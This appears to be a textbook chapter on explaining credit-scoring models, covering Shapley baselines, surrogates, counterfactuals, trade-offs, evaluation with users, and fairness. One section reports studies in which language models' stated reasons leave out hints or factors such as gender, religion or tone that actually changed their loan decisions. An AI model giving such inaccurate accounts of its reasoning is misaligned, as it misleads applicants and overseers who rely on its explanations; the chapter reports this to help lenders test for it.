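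φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every subset S of the other inputs. v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have baseline values. The factorials weight the subsets so that the result is an average over all the orders in which a program could switch the inputs from their baseline values to the applicant's.

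Two inputs can be switched in only two orders. Suppose an applicant has a stable income and no arrears, while the baseline applicant has arrears and no stable income. If the program switches income first, the score rises from 0.2 to 0.5, and removing the arrears raises it to 0.8. If it removes the arrears first, the score rises from 0.2 to 0.3, and switching income raises it to 0.8. Income contributes 0.3 in one order and 0.5 in the other, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.4. The absence of arrears contributes 0.3 and 0.1, so its value is 0.2. The two values add up to the full difference of 0.6, and each includes half of the extra 0.2 that comes from having both a stable income and no arrears.

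The computation needed for an exact result grows quickly, because the number of subsets doubles with each input. Twenty inputs have 1,048,576 subsets, so common programs only sample them. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) reduce the number by grouping related inputs. They treat a borrower's credit limit, balance and utilisation (the share of the limit in use) as one block, since changing one without the others would create a record that no applicant could have. Six blocks need only 64 evaluations per comparison. But if a letter gives "revolving credit" as the main reason, the applicant can't tell whether her balance is too high or her limit too low.

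Local surrogates are approximations from the start. The best-known method is LIME, which, as Long, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI*, describe it, approximates a black-box model in the vicinity of one prediction. In simplified form, it looks for the formula g that minimises

Σ w(z) × [ f(z) − g(z) ]²

where each z is an altered copy of the application, f(z) is the model's score for it, and the weight w(z) is larger for copies closer to the original. For a refused applicant with a stable income and arrears, suppose the program gives all four possible applications equal weight. The fitted formula then assigns 0.4 to income and 0.2 to the absence of arrears. If it uses only her own application and the two that differ from it in one answer, both weights are 0.3. Income looks either twice as important as arrears or equally important, depending on how wide a neighbourhood the developer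 chose. The weights also need not add up to any difference between scores. That is tolerable when a developer is exploring a vendor's model, but a poor basis for a refusal letter.

A counterfactual method searches for the altered application x′ that is closest to the original x and scores at least 0.6. For the same refused applicant, the counterfactual is to clear the arrears, the only single change that raises her score. With more inputs, the developer has to define "close". *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) points out that choosing the nearest accepted application assumes that an applicant can improve all her attributes equally well. The lender can penalise difficult changes more heavily and exclude impossible ones, such as becoming younger.

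Telling the applicant to "clear your arrears" can still mislead her. The lender's rule counts a missed payment for two years, so paying the debt may not change her score immediately. The letter should give the date on which the missed payment stops counting. The lender might also retrain its model before then, so it should either promise to honour the letter's advice for a fixed period or say that it makes no such promise.

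Example-based explanations show the officer other cases instead of dividing up a score. *XAIR* classes nearest-neighbour models, which base a prediction on the most similar past cases, as white-box models. For a tree ensemble, the developer has to add a measure of similarity. Sudjianto and Burakov count how many trees place two records in the same final branch, so the measure reflects what the model uses. The officer could then see that four of the six most similar borrowers repaid, and compare their files with the current applicant's.

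A language model can explain outputs, including its own, in fluent prose. Suppose the lender uses one to read applicants' letters about gaps in their employment and rate how convincing they are. If an officer asks why it gave a rating, the model generates reasons by predicting likely words from the text so far. This doesn't guarantee that the reasons match the computation behind the rating, so the lender has to test them before relying on them. The lender can more safely use a language model to reword reasons that another program has calculated, provided that software checks every figure and document name against the log. For the refusal letter, fixed sentence plans like those of Huynh and colleagues are still safer.

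### The choice of baseline

Shapley values explain the difference between an applicant's score and a baseline score, so they depend on the baseline as much as on the applicant. The table shows three baselines for the refused applicant, who has a stable income and arrears and scores 0.5. The last row assumes that 80% of applicants have a stable income and that 90% have no arrears, whether or not their income is stable.

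| Baseline | Its score | Her income | Her arrears | What a letter would imply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither a stable income nor a clean record | 0.2 | +0.3 | 0 | Nothing counted against her |
| Both | 0.8 | 0 | −0.3 | Her arrears explain the refusal |
| Average over all applicants | 0.674 | +0.078 | −0.252 | Her income helped slightly and her arrears hurt |

All three rows are correct, since in each the two contributions add up to the applicant's score minus the baseline score. However, a letter based on the first row would tell her only what was good about an application that was refused. The second row agrees with the counterfactual and answers her question of why she did not get what successful applicants got.

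Developers often justify Shapley values with a theorem that no other method has the same set of desirable properties. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, object that developers can apply the method to a model in many ways, with very different results, so the theorem does not single out one explanation. They named the version with a fixed comparison case Baseline Shapley. The lender still has to decide which two scores to compare before using the theorem to divide the gap between them.

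Readable models have the same problem, although it is easier to miss. In the lender's earlier formula for default risk, the coefficient for time in a job was −0.1 per year, so an applicant's three years contributed −0.3 to her log-odds, which seems to count in her favour. That figure compares her with someone who has just started. Compared with an approved borrower who has been in the same job for five years, her shorter time contributes +0.2 and counts against her.

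A real lender that compares refused applicants with approved ones also has to choose which of thousands of approved people to use. Sudjianto and Burakov tested the effect of this choice on simulated credit records, with 400 refused applicants in each of five runs. They compared each applicant with two groups of 50 people who had only just passed, one chosen at random and the other for similarity to the applicant. The main reason for the refusal differed between the two comparisons for 32% of applicants. One applicant had a recent serious late payment and was using 53% of her credit limit. Compared with the random group, the late payment was the main reason. The similar group had comparable payment histories but used only 27% of their limits on average, so the main reason in that comparison was her credit use.

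The researchers had written the simulation, so they also knew each applicant's true risk. When they explained the true risk instead of the trained model's estimate, the main reason changed for only about 7% of applicants. In this simulation, the choice of comparison mattered much more than the model's errors. Real credit files may behave differently, but *Towards Explainable Deep Learning for Credit Lending* (2018) had found that changing the reference point could affect an explanation as much as the applicant's own profile.

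Choosing a baseline is an ethical decision as well as a technical one, because the baseline sets the standard to which the lender holds an applicant. According to *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, common practice is to compare a refused applicant with someone who has the highest or nearly the highest values on every feature. The explanation may then list shortcomings that many approved borrowers share. Comparing her only with similar people can instead hide a reason for the refusal. If the lender compares agency workers only with approved agency workers, the type of contract will never appear as a reason, even if it is why the lender refuses so many of them.

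Some versions of the method fill in missing inputs from people who resemble the applicant instead of using a fixed baseline, and these can assign importance to something the model never uses. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives an example in which an input with a coefficient of zero receives as much credit as one the model uses, because the two are correlated. The lender's model does not use sex, but under the original rule, which required a permanent contract, the average score was 0.674 for men and 0.578 for women. Such a version would therefore attribute part of a woman's low score to her sex. That result could be useful to an auditor, but a letter that named sex as a reason would misdescribe the calculation.

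The lender should choose the baseline in the specification, before it sees which reasons result, and apply the same rule to everyone. Otherwise it could try several baselines and keep the one whose reasons are least embarrassing to it. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), a paper on explaining models of physical systems, recommends reporting the baseline with every attribution because changing the baseline changes the question being answered. The refusal letter could do this with a phrase such as "compared with applicants who were just above our limit". The lender would still have to choose a baseline under US credit law, since Sudjianto and Burakov report that the law's official interpretations describe comparisons both with applicants at or just above the passing score and with all applicants.

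### The procedure for trade-offs

The HLEG expects the key requirements to conflict. Under the accountability requirement, it says an organisation should identify the interests and values involved, acknowledge the conflict openly, and evaluate the options by their risk to ethical principles, including fundamental rights. The organisation should document the reasons for its choice. Whoever decides is accountable for the choice and must keep reviewing whether it is still appropriate. If no option is ethically acceptable, the organisation should not develop, deploy or use the system in that form.

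The words "in that form" allow a redesign. If the lender cannot justify automated refusals, it might still be able to justify a model that suggests which documents an officer should check. The HLEG also says that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute, so an organisation cannot weigh them against profit or convenience.

The procedure provides no scale for weighing the requirements, so two managers could follow every step in good faith and reach opposite decisions. A dishonest manager could also use it to justify whatever the sales department wanted. The lender can reduce this risk by setting limits before it measures anything, for example on how much accuracy it will give up for a readable model. It should also invite someone who represents the people at risk, such as the debt adviser from its panel, to comment on the draft decision. Before weighing the options, the team should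 check whether another design would avoid the conflict, because many apparent trade-offs come from comparing only two alternatives.

### Accuracy against interpretability

The HLEG says that making a system more explainable may reduce its accuracy. *Transparent AI* (2025) sets out both sides of the dispute. Rudin and colleagues argue that interpretable models can match or outperform black boxes in many high-stakes applications. But the accuracy gap may be wider when the data has very many inputs or subtle patterns. For example, a readable formula over the individual pixels of a photograph is unlikely to recognise much of what the photograph shows.

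Loan data is more like a spreadsheet, and the accuracy gap tends to be smaller for such data. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that additive models remain competitive with neural networks on this kind of data, particularly when there is little of it. Additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many inputs. The same paper reports that gradient-boosted trees, ensembles in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, generally outperform deep neural networks on spreadsheet-like data. The lender should therefore compare its readable model with a boosted ensemble rather than a neural network.

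New interpretable methods have narrowed the gap further. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network designed to be readable, which was more accurate than other interpretable models on nearly all the datasets tested. The network matched a leading boosted ensemble on two datasets and was slightly less accurate on another. On one dataset, logistic regression, the kind of formula the lender started with, was as accurate as the network.

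*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), a much larger comparison, evaluated 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. Two kinds of model usually performed best at predicting quantities: additive models built from boosted trees, and short formulas found by automated search. The characteristics of a dataset indicated which methods would do well on it. Rankings were less predictable for classification, which includes predicting whether a borrower will default, so the lender should include several readable models in its test on past loans. Methods designed to produce very compact models took significantly longer to train, but this matters little to a lender that retrains a few times a year.

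The evidence supports starting with a readable model and switching to the ensemble only if test results justify it. Suppose the lender decides in advance to accept the readable model if it leads to no more than ten additional defaults per 10,000 applications than the ensemble. It then tests both models on 10,000 past loans. Each model approves 7,000, including 500 that the other rejects. Of the loans that only the readable model approves, 60 ended in default, compared with 39 of those that only the ensemble approves.

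The ensemble thus avoids 21 defaults and, since both models approve the same number of loans, lends to 21 more people who repay. With a sample of this size, the true advantage could be from about 3 to 39. Those 21 people have a strong interest in accuracy, and an exact explanation of a wrong refusal would help them little. But all 3,000 refused applicants need reasons, and officers and auditors have to find faults in the model.

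A readable model can reveal faults that an accuracy test misses. For example, loan officers may have approved applicants with three missed payments only if a wealthy relative guaranteed the loan. If most of these borrowers repaid, a model may learn that a third missed payment lowers the risk. It will do well on past loans because the test data contains the same pattern, but a credit expert who looks at its curve of risk against missed payments will notice at once that something is wrong. Tests on past loans also reveal little about the applicants a lender refused, who may default much more often. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, an earlier lending policy had approved 69% of applicants, of whom 3.3% defaulted, while the default rate among all applicants was 8.7%.

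Before choosing, the lender could look for an interaction between inputs that the ensemble uses and the readable model lacks. Koike argues that simple models can match standard ones if they capture the right pairs of inputs. Suppose adding a term for debt combined with time in the job removes 15 of the 21 extra defaults. The remaining six are within the limit, so the lender chooses the readable model. The head of credit systems signs a record of both test results, the limit and the reasons for the choice, and repeats the comparison at each retraining.

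If the gap had stayed at 21, the lender could reasonably have chosen the ensemble, used Shapley values for its letters and checked the model's behaviour more closely, instead of relying on the HLEG's fallback for unexplainable models.

### Privacy against explanation

An explanation of one person's case can reveal another person's data. If an example-based explanation shows the officer a similar past borrower with her employer, district and debts, the officer may recognise a neighbour. A counterfactual method can cause the same problem if it returns a real approved applicant as the nearest successful case, and so can an attribution method that uses a single real person as the baseline. An applicant who reads in a letter that "your debts are €6,000 higher than the comparison applicant's" can work out the other person's debts by subtraction.

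Bitkom lists membership inference, a less direct leak, among the attacks that can expose sensitive training data. The attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training set, often by exploiting models' tendency to make more confident predictions on records they were trained on. In a lender's training set, membership alone means that the person once had a loan. Detailed explanations give an attacker more numbers to work with than a plain yes-or-no decision.

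The applicant wants a specific reason, while past borrowers, who do not know that the lender is using their records and have no say in the letter, want privacy. The lender can often satisfy both by comparing applicants with an invented person or a group average. Sudjianto and Burakov's averages over 50 approved applicants, for example, would conceal most individual values. An invented person must be plausible, because a model's score for a combination of characteristics that never occurs may mean very little.

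The lender might require at least 20 members in every comparison group, round all amounts in letters, and remove employers and districts from the examples officers see. Each measure makes the explanation slightly less precise. If rounding changes the order of the main reasons in some letters, the lender has to round less or give the reasons without amounts. The data protection officer can be responsible for these limits and ask a colleague to try to identify past borrowers from a batch of letters before release. The record should also include a requirement to repeat this test whenever the explanation method changes.

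The two-input model avoids nearly all of this because it distinguishes only four kinds of applicant, and thousands of people fit each description. Every additional input makes records more distinctive, which is another reason to prefer a small model when it is accurate enough.

### Disclosure against trade secrets and gaming

Companies often resist detailed explanations because a competitor could copy the model. The Ethics Guidelines state that auditability does not always require information about business models and intellectual property to be openly available. This does not justify refusing all explanation, because a company can give different recipients different information. A lender, for example, can let an auditor inspect the whole model under a confidentiality agreement, while a loan applicant needs to know only what affected her own case.

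How much a letter reveals about the lender's model depends on its content. The lender's earlier formula for default risk has a constant and three coefficients, so four applicants with sufficiently different circumstances who learned their exact risk could work out all four numbers with school algebra. Letters that contain only the counterfactual reveal much less, although somebody with hundreds of them could estimate the boundary between approval and refusal. The lender should also consider what it would lose by disclosure. A competitor could fit a similar formula to its own loan records, so the secret may be worth less than the legal department assumes.

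US rules let lenders give reasons that disclose little. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, does not require lenders to describe how or why a factor counted against an applicant. A lender may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Most applicants could guess that their residence was too short, but an applicant could not tell from "number of credit accounts" whether she had too many or too few. The reasons must still accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. The European lender can adopt the same accuracy requirement for its own trade-offs, so that it may shorten a reason to protect secrecy as long as the reason stays accurate. Its letters must include more than the US minimum, because its specification requires the smallest set of changes that would have led to approval.

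The lender may also worry about gaming, where applicants who know which answers raise their score change them without becoming more likely to repay. The lender first has to separate gaming from improvement. An applicant who pays off her arrears after learning that they count has done what the lender wants, while one who persuades her employer to call a temporary contract permanent is no more likely to repay. The lender's newer income rule, which uses twelve months of regular pay under any contract, is harder to manipulate and easier to verify from payslips. The best response to gaming is therefore often to replace the weak input, since keeping it secret would only hide the weakness.

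Some details should stay confidential, such as the checks that detect forged payslips. If the lender refuses an applicant because of such a check, she still needs to know which document it doubts so that she can prove it genuine, but not which feature of the file raised the suspicion. The head of fraud prevention can be accountable for what the refusal letters leave out, and the auditor can check each year that the lender withholds these details only when it suspects fraud.

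A vendor's contract can make an acceptable trade-off impossible. A company might offer the lender a more accurate score on condition that the lender tells applicants nothing about the reasons behind it. Even if the gain in accuracy is real, refused applicants could no longer find or dispute a mistake, and a confidential audit would not help them in time to buy a house. The lender can ask the vendor to let it give applicants reasons for individual decisions while the model stays secret. If the vendor refuses, the HLEG's procedure rules out using the score to decide on loans. The lender could still use it to sort the queue of incoming applications.

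## Testing whether explanations are accurate and useful

The lender in the example has chosen a readable model, so it can take the reasons in its refusal letters straight from the calculation. It still has to test the letters, because a programmer may have linked the wrong sentence to an input and applicants may be unable to use even a correct letter. A lender with a tree ensemble also has to check that the explanations it adds match the model. Software can do much of this checking, but only tests with people can show whether an explanation helps them.

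### Fidelity, stability and agreement

Fidelity is easiest to compute when the explanation is a rule. A program applies the rule g and the model f to n applications and counts how often they lead to the same decision:

fidelity = (1/n) × Σ 1[g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)]

The term 1[…] equals 1 if the two decisions match and 0 if they don't. Suppose the lender's website sums up the two-input model as "We approve applicants who have no arrears." The applicants in one district are as follows.

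| Applicant has | Share of applicants | Model | Rule | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither a stable income nor a clean record | 10% | Refusal | Refusal | Yes |
| A stable income only | 20% | Refusal | Refusal | Yes |
| No arrears only | 30% | Refusal | Approval | No |
| Both | 40% | Approval | Approval | Yes |

The rule matches the model for three of the four types, which make up 10 + 20 + 40 = 70% of applicants, so its fidelity is 70%. But it is wrong for everyone in the third row. These people have paid their debts on time and read on the website that this is enough, but they get a refusal.

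A fidelity of 70% is also only 10 percentage points higher than the rule "We refuse everyone" would achieve, since the model refuses 60% of these applicants. The website's rule is right for only half of the refused applicants, who most need an explanation. Its fidelity also depends on who applies. If 80% of applicants had a stable income and 90% had no arrears, as in the earlier example, only 18% would belong to the third type, and the website's rule would have a fidelity of 82%.

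The lender should therefore report both the average fidelity and the lowest fidelity for any type of applicant. This is closer to the standard in *XAIR*, where an explanation should describe the model correctly for every combination of inputs.

If an explanation predicts a score, the program can measure the average error instead. A local surrogate fitted to all four types with equal weight gives the formula 0.15 + 0.4 × (stable income) + 0.2 × (no arrears). It leads to the right decision for every type, but every score is off by 0.05. It also implies that clearing arrears would add 0.2 to the score of an applicant with a stable income, when it would really add 0.3. An explanation can therefore have perfect fidelity for decisions and still misstate how much a factor changes the score.

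Stability concerns how much an explanation changes when the application changes slightly. A common measure is the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the input:

instability(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

Here e(x) is the list of attributions for application x, x′ is any similar application, and the double bars measure distance. The lender's earlier formula for default risk multiplied the share of income spent on debt by 3. If that share rises from 0.50 to 0.51, the exact attribution rises from 1.50 to 1.53, and the ratio is 3. A method based on random sampling might return 1.50 and then 1.20, which gives a ratio of 30 although the application has barely changed. The developers have to put all inputs on a common scale first, because a change of 1 is large for years in a job but tiny for euros of income.

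Low instability does not guarantee good explanations, since a method that gave every applicant the same reasons would be perfectly stable. Explanations also ought to change abruptly at the income rule's twelve-month limit, so the test is fairest for pairs of applications with nearly the same score. If the method uses sampling, the lender should explain the same application several times, because any difference between the runs comes from the sampling.

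Agreement is the overlap between two methods' main reasons:

agreement = |Tₐ ∩ T_b| / k

Tₐ and T_b are the sets of k inputs that methods a and b rank as most important. If one method lists missed payments, debt and time in the job, and another lists missed payments, debt and credit use, they share two of their three inputs, so their agreement is 2/3. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that post-hoc methods often give conflicting explanations for the same model and case.

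Two methods can conflict without either being faulty. In the earlier example, two baselines led to different but equally correct reasons for the same refusal. Low agreement is still a good reason to look more closely at a case. High agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because two methods can agree and both be wrong, for instance when both query the model with combinations of inputs that no applicant could have.

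### Designing a test with people

An explanation can pass all these tests and still be incomprehensible. The lender can check for this by measuring simulatability, which *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines as how well someone can predict a model's outputs when given its explanations. For example, an officer might read ten explained decisions and then predict the model's next ten.

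Language models can stand in for the officers. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026), a language model reads an input, the system's output and the explanation, then predicts how the system will behave in new situations. The accuracy of these predictions is used to measure the explanation's faithfulness. This is inexpensive, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that such simulators can bypass the explanation. For example, a capable model may guess a loan decision from the application alone. The lender should therefore run the simulator with and without the explanation and count only the difference in accuracy. Even this does not show what a tired officer or a worried applicant would understand.

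| What the lender measures | What participants do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Predict the model's decisions on new cases | Correct predictions, compared with a group that saw no explanation |
| Correct reliance | Decide cases in which some scores are wrong | Share of correct scores followed, and share of wrong scores rejected |
| Ability to contest | Read a refusal letter with a planted mistake | Share who find the mistake and say how to dispute it |
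| Satisfaction | Rate the explanation | Average rating |

*An Overview of Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (Xai)* (2024) advises evaluators to decide the objective and scope of a study first, then what to measure and how, and finally the participants and procedure. Many of the studies it reviews recruited people from online panels in place of real users. Such a panel may be adequate for testing a credit refusal letter if it includes people who have been refused credit. It is a poor substitute for credit officers, whose habits and knowledge other people lack.

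To test the officers' screen, the lender can randomly assign officers to three groups. The first sees only the application, the second also sees the score, and the third sees the application, the score and its explanation. Comparing the second and third groups isolates the effect of the explanation. Comparing the first and third would measure the combined effect of the score and the explanation.

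A lender with few officers can show each one the information in stages. The officer decides alone, revises her decision after seeing the score, and revises it again after seeing the explanation. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) uses this design to separate the effect of the score from the effect of the explanation within one decision. However, deciding three times may make the officer more careful than she would be on a normal day. In either design, the lender has to include wrong scores and write its analysis plan before it collects any data.

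Tests like these are uncommon. A literature review cited in the *Overview* found that 22% of research on explainable AI tested explanations in a user study, while 33% relied on anecdotal evidence.

### Whether explanations help people reject wrong advice

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines the results of 27 articles on classification tasks. It reports effects in standard deviations, which makes different experiments comparable.

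| Comparison | Participants | Effect of explained advice on performance |
|---|---|---|
| With no AI support | 4,589 | +0.52 |
| With AI advice alone | 7,706 | +0.09 |
| With AI advice alone, only studies at low risk of bias | | +0.05, not statistically significant |

Most of the benefit therefore came from the advice itself. Studies at high risk of bias reported a gain of 0.28 over advice alone, so the average of 0.09 may well be too high. Haag found no significant difference between attributions, counterfactuals and examples, although the results varied between tasks.

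These figures measure overall accuracy, which can rise even if people accept every mistake. Mishra and colleagues counted correct and wrong advice separately. In their preregistered experiment, 240 people each judged whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable. A language model advised them, and the researchers chose the cars so that its advice was right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also received written explanations.

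With explanations, participants followed correct advice more often, in 74.6% of cases instead of 69.9%. They rejected wrong advice in 37.7% of cases instead of 40.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Since three quarters of the advice was correct, their overall accuracy rose from

0.75 × 69.9 + 0.25 × 40.0 = 62.4%

to

0.75 × 74.6 + 0.25 × 37.7 = 65.4%.

Reporting only this rise of three percentage points would hide the fact that participants had become no better at spotting errors. They would have reached 75% accuracy by accepting all of the advice. The standard deviation of accuracy between participants was 11.5 percentage points, so Haag's average effect of 0.09 standard deviations would be about one point in this experiment.

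Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants two partial assessments, one based on the photographs and one on the car's specifications. These participants rejected 35.8% of wrong advice, compared with 41.9% among the others. When the two assessments agreed, people treated this as proof that the advice was correct, although the researchers had designed the study so that agreement was unrelated to correctness. Showing an officer several reasons that all support the same conclusion could have a similar effect.

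Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalysed two experiments in which 146 people decided on loan applications and 96 screened job candidates. They compared explanations of a single case with more general, rule-based ones. When the AI was right, single-case explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by 46%.

When the AI was wrong and reported low confidence, the effect of explaining the single case depended on how much participants enjoy effortful thinking. Copying of wrong advice fell from about 28% to 11% among those who enjoy it less, but rose from 17% to about 24% among those who enjoy it more. This result comes from only 133 decisions and barely reached statistical significance, and the analysis had no group without explanations. The lender should not sort officers by personality on this basis, but it should check whether explanations mislead some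 officers even when the average result is good.

Fluent text explanations seem to carry a particular risk of leading people to rely on wrong predictions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations by language models brought no meaningful gain in accuracy, and that reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people without AI experience who read text explanations switched to the AI's wrong suggestion in 73.3% of cases, although this result was not tested statistically.

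*Knowing (Not) to Know* reports more encouraging results from two experiments in which domain experts could either make a prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI. Experts who had received an explanation of the AI's overall logic became better at judging their own ability, and they delegated more often and more effectively. Deciding when to delegate differs from spotting a wrong score, but the result is a reason to teach officers how the whole model works before they see their first case.

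On current evidence, the lender should not expect explanations to correct automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. The most consistent effect of explanations is that people agree with the AI more often. The lender's specification already requires the officer to note her own view first and provides her with the payslips and the credit bureau report. These features may help her spot a wrong input more than the explanation does, and the lender can test them separately.

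### Why satisfaction is a poor substitute

A satisfaction survey is much cheaper than an experiment with planted errors. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated explained advice as more helpful than unexplained advice, by up to half a standard deviation. They also reported using the explanations in 48.1% of cases where the AI was wrong, not much less than the 55.5% where it was right. The helpfulness ratings do not show whether the explanations helped participants notice those errors or made the errors more convincing.

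People's ratings of an explanation also depend on whether the decision went their way. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which people judged a system's fairness mainly by whether the outcome favoured them. It also cites work in which explanations with no real content increased trust. Approved applicants will probably like almost any letter, while refused applicants may rate an accurate letter poorly because it contains bad news.

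A lender that chose its letters by their satisfaction ratings could end up with the ones least likely to reveal a mistake. Deck and colleagues describe an experiment that found this incentive, since a company can reduce negative feedback by selecting explanations that make unfair treatment harder to notice. Satisfaction is still worth measuring because it can help identify rude or confusing sentences, but it should not count towards the other three results.

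### Language models' stated reasons

Researchers often test whether a language model's stated reasons are faithful by adding a misleading hint to a question. If the hint changes the answer, a faithful explanation should mention it.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced a reasoning model, a language model that writes intermediate text before its answer. In 55.4% of them, the intermediate text referred to the hint but the answer did not. In another 11.8%, neither did. Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint in about two thirds of cases. The study identified references to hints by keyword, and a text can contain a keyword without admitting that the hint mattered, so the true omission rate may be higher. *Lie to Me* (2026) found unfaithful reasoning in several model families, with large differences between them. Hints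 that exerted social pressure appeared in the stated reasoning less often than hints that involved breaking a rule. This is a concern for a lender that uses a language model to read persuasive letters from applicants.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models up to 2,500 synthetic loan applications, each in two versions that differed in one respect, such as the applicant's gender or the tone of the letter. They looked for factors that significantly changed decisions but were cited in the models' stated reasoning in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

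Five of the seven models favoured women in this way, by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points. Two favoured formally written applications, by 3.3 and 4.4 points. Claude Sonnet 4 approved one of two applications with identical finances and refused the other after a change in the applicant's religion. Its explanations cited the same debt-to-income ratio for both decisions, calling it an insurmountable concern in the refusal and acceptable in the approval.

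All seven models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The researchers also note that a rewritten application can differ from the original in more ways than intended. When they deliberately gave a model hidden biases, their method found 85% of them and missed the rest.

Stated reasons can still be useful, however. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether models' explanations help other models predict their behaviour on related inputs. Explanations from every model tested improved prediction accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and those from the best models corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. The two sets of findings are compatible because an explanation can contain useful information about how a model usually decides and still leave out the factor that decided one applicant's case. General information may be enough for a developer, but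 the applicant needs to know about that factor.

Testing an explanation by experiment is safer than judging how convincing it sounds. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, edited prompts and measured how often the model's behaviour changed. For example, Google's Gemma 3 misdescribed what a short program does in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed two of the program's parameters. This supports the explanation that the names had misled the model. Three tools that read a model's internal activity did not help an AI agent predict such effects any better than it could from the transcript alone. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that evaluators should not treat a single run as definitive, because a language model's output varies from run to run.

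The lender could apply this to the language model that reads applicants' letters about gaps in their employment. It takes 200 letters and has each rewritten in a formal and an informal style, with the same facts. Suppose the model accepts only the formal version in 18 cases and only the informal version in six. Formal writing then raises the acceptance rate by (18 − 6) / 200 = 6 percentage points. McNemar's test, which Arcuschin and colleagues also used, compares the two counts:

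(18 − 6)² / (18 + 6) = 6.0

Chance alone would produce a result above 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so tone probably matters. If the stated reasons mention tone in only three of the 24 cases, an officer who reads them will not notice its effect.

A system that gives explanations in prose therefore needs a second source for its reasons. The lender could use the language model only to extract facts, such as the dates and cause of a gap, which an officer can check against the letter. The readable model would then make the estimate and provide the reasons.

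### What explanations can show about fairness

Companies and researchers often present explanations as a way to make AI fair. Deck and colleagues reviewed 175 articles, which they found through a database search in September 2022 and by following references, and sorted what the articles said into seven claims. The right-hand column gives a main objection to each claim.

| Claim about explanations | Objection |
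|---|---|
| They help achieve fairness in general | Fairness has several meanings, which can conflict |
| People can use them to report whether a model is fair | A model can ignore sex and still approve fewer women |
| People can use them to find the sources of unfairness | The answer depends on the definition of fairness the analyst assumes |
| People can use them to reduce unfairness | Removing information about a group can make a model less accurate for that group |
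| They inform people's judgement of fairness | Whoever provides the explanations can choose misleading ones |
| They make people see a system as fairer | People may come to see an unfair system as fair |
| They let people apply their own idea of fairness | Common methods do not show which decisions are unfair |

The lender's two-input model illustrates the objection about sex. Sex is not an input, so its attribution under a fixed baseline is exactly zero for every applicant. Yet the original income rule, which required a permanent contract, led to approval rates of 72% for men and 54% for women. Deck and colleagues conclude that low importance of a sensitive attribute is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness between groups. It is not necessary because a model may have to account for a group's different circumstances to treat it equally well.

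Developers can also manipulate explanations. The survey cites work in which researchers made sensitive attributes appear less important while making the outcomes more unequal. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns that post-hoc methods cannot reliably certify that a model is fair if they can only query it. An auditor therefore needs the lender's decisions, and preferably its model, as well as its explanations.

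An explanation can be unfair even if the decisions it explains are fair. The website's rule, "We approve applicants who have no arrears", is wrong for people who have a clean record but no stable income. Under the original income rule, these people made up 18% of men (20% × 90%) and 36% of women (40% × 90%), so the website rule's fidelity was 82% for men but only 64% for women. Under the current income rule, 79% of women have a stable income, and the website rule's fidelity for them rises to about 81%. This is close to the figure for men, although the explanation is still poor for both groups.

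Explanations can help people find the cause of a difference that another test has found, as when the auditor traces unequal approval rates to the income rule. They can also reveal an input that the lender should not be using. But the lender needs direct tests to establish whether there is a difference.

| Test | What the lender compares | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rates | The share of each group that it approves | Whether the difference has a good reason |
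| Wrong refusals | The share of each group's reliable borrowers that it refuses | Refused applicants whose later repayment nobody can observe |
| Meaning of the score | Default rates of people in different groups with the same score | Errors among refused applicants |
| Paired applications | Decisions on two applications that differ only in sex or name | Stand-ins for sex, such as the type of contract |
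| Quality of explanations | Fidelity, and success in finding mistakes, for each group | Unfair decisions with accurate explanations |

No single measure in the table is sufficient. The two-input model would pass the paired test, because changing an applicant's sex cannot change its score, but it would fail on approval rates. If groups repay at different rates, the lender usually cannot equalise all of the first three measures at once, so it has to choose which to prioritise, however accurate its explanations are.

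### Setting a pass mark

The Guidelines contain no numerical thresholds for these tests, so the lender has to set its own. It can start by converting percentages into numbers of people. If a tree ensemble refuses 3,000 applicants a year and 5% of the refusal letters give the wrong main reason, 150 people a year get such a letter. The debt adviser on the panel will find it easier to judge whether that number is acceptable than whether 95% fidelity is.

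The pass mark should also depend on what the alternatives would achieve. For a readable model it should be 100%, because every letter can match the calculation and a program can check each one before it is sent. A lender that prefers the ensemble has to justify any lower mark as part of its case for choosing that model. The mark must also be higher than the score of an empty explanation, such as "We refuse everyone", which scores 60%.

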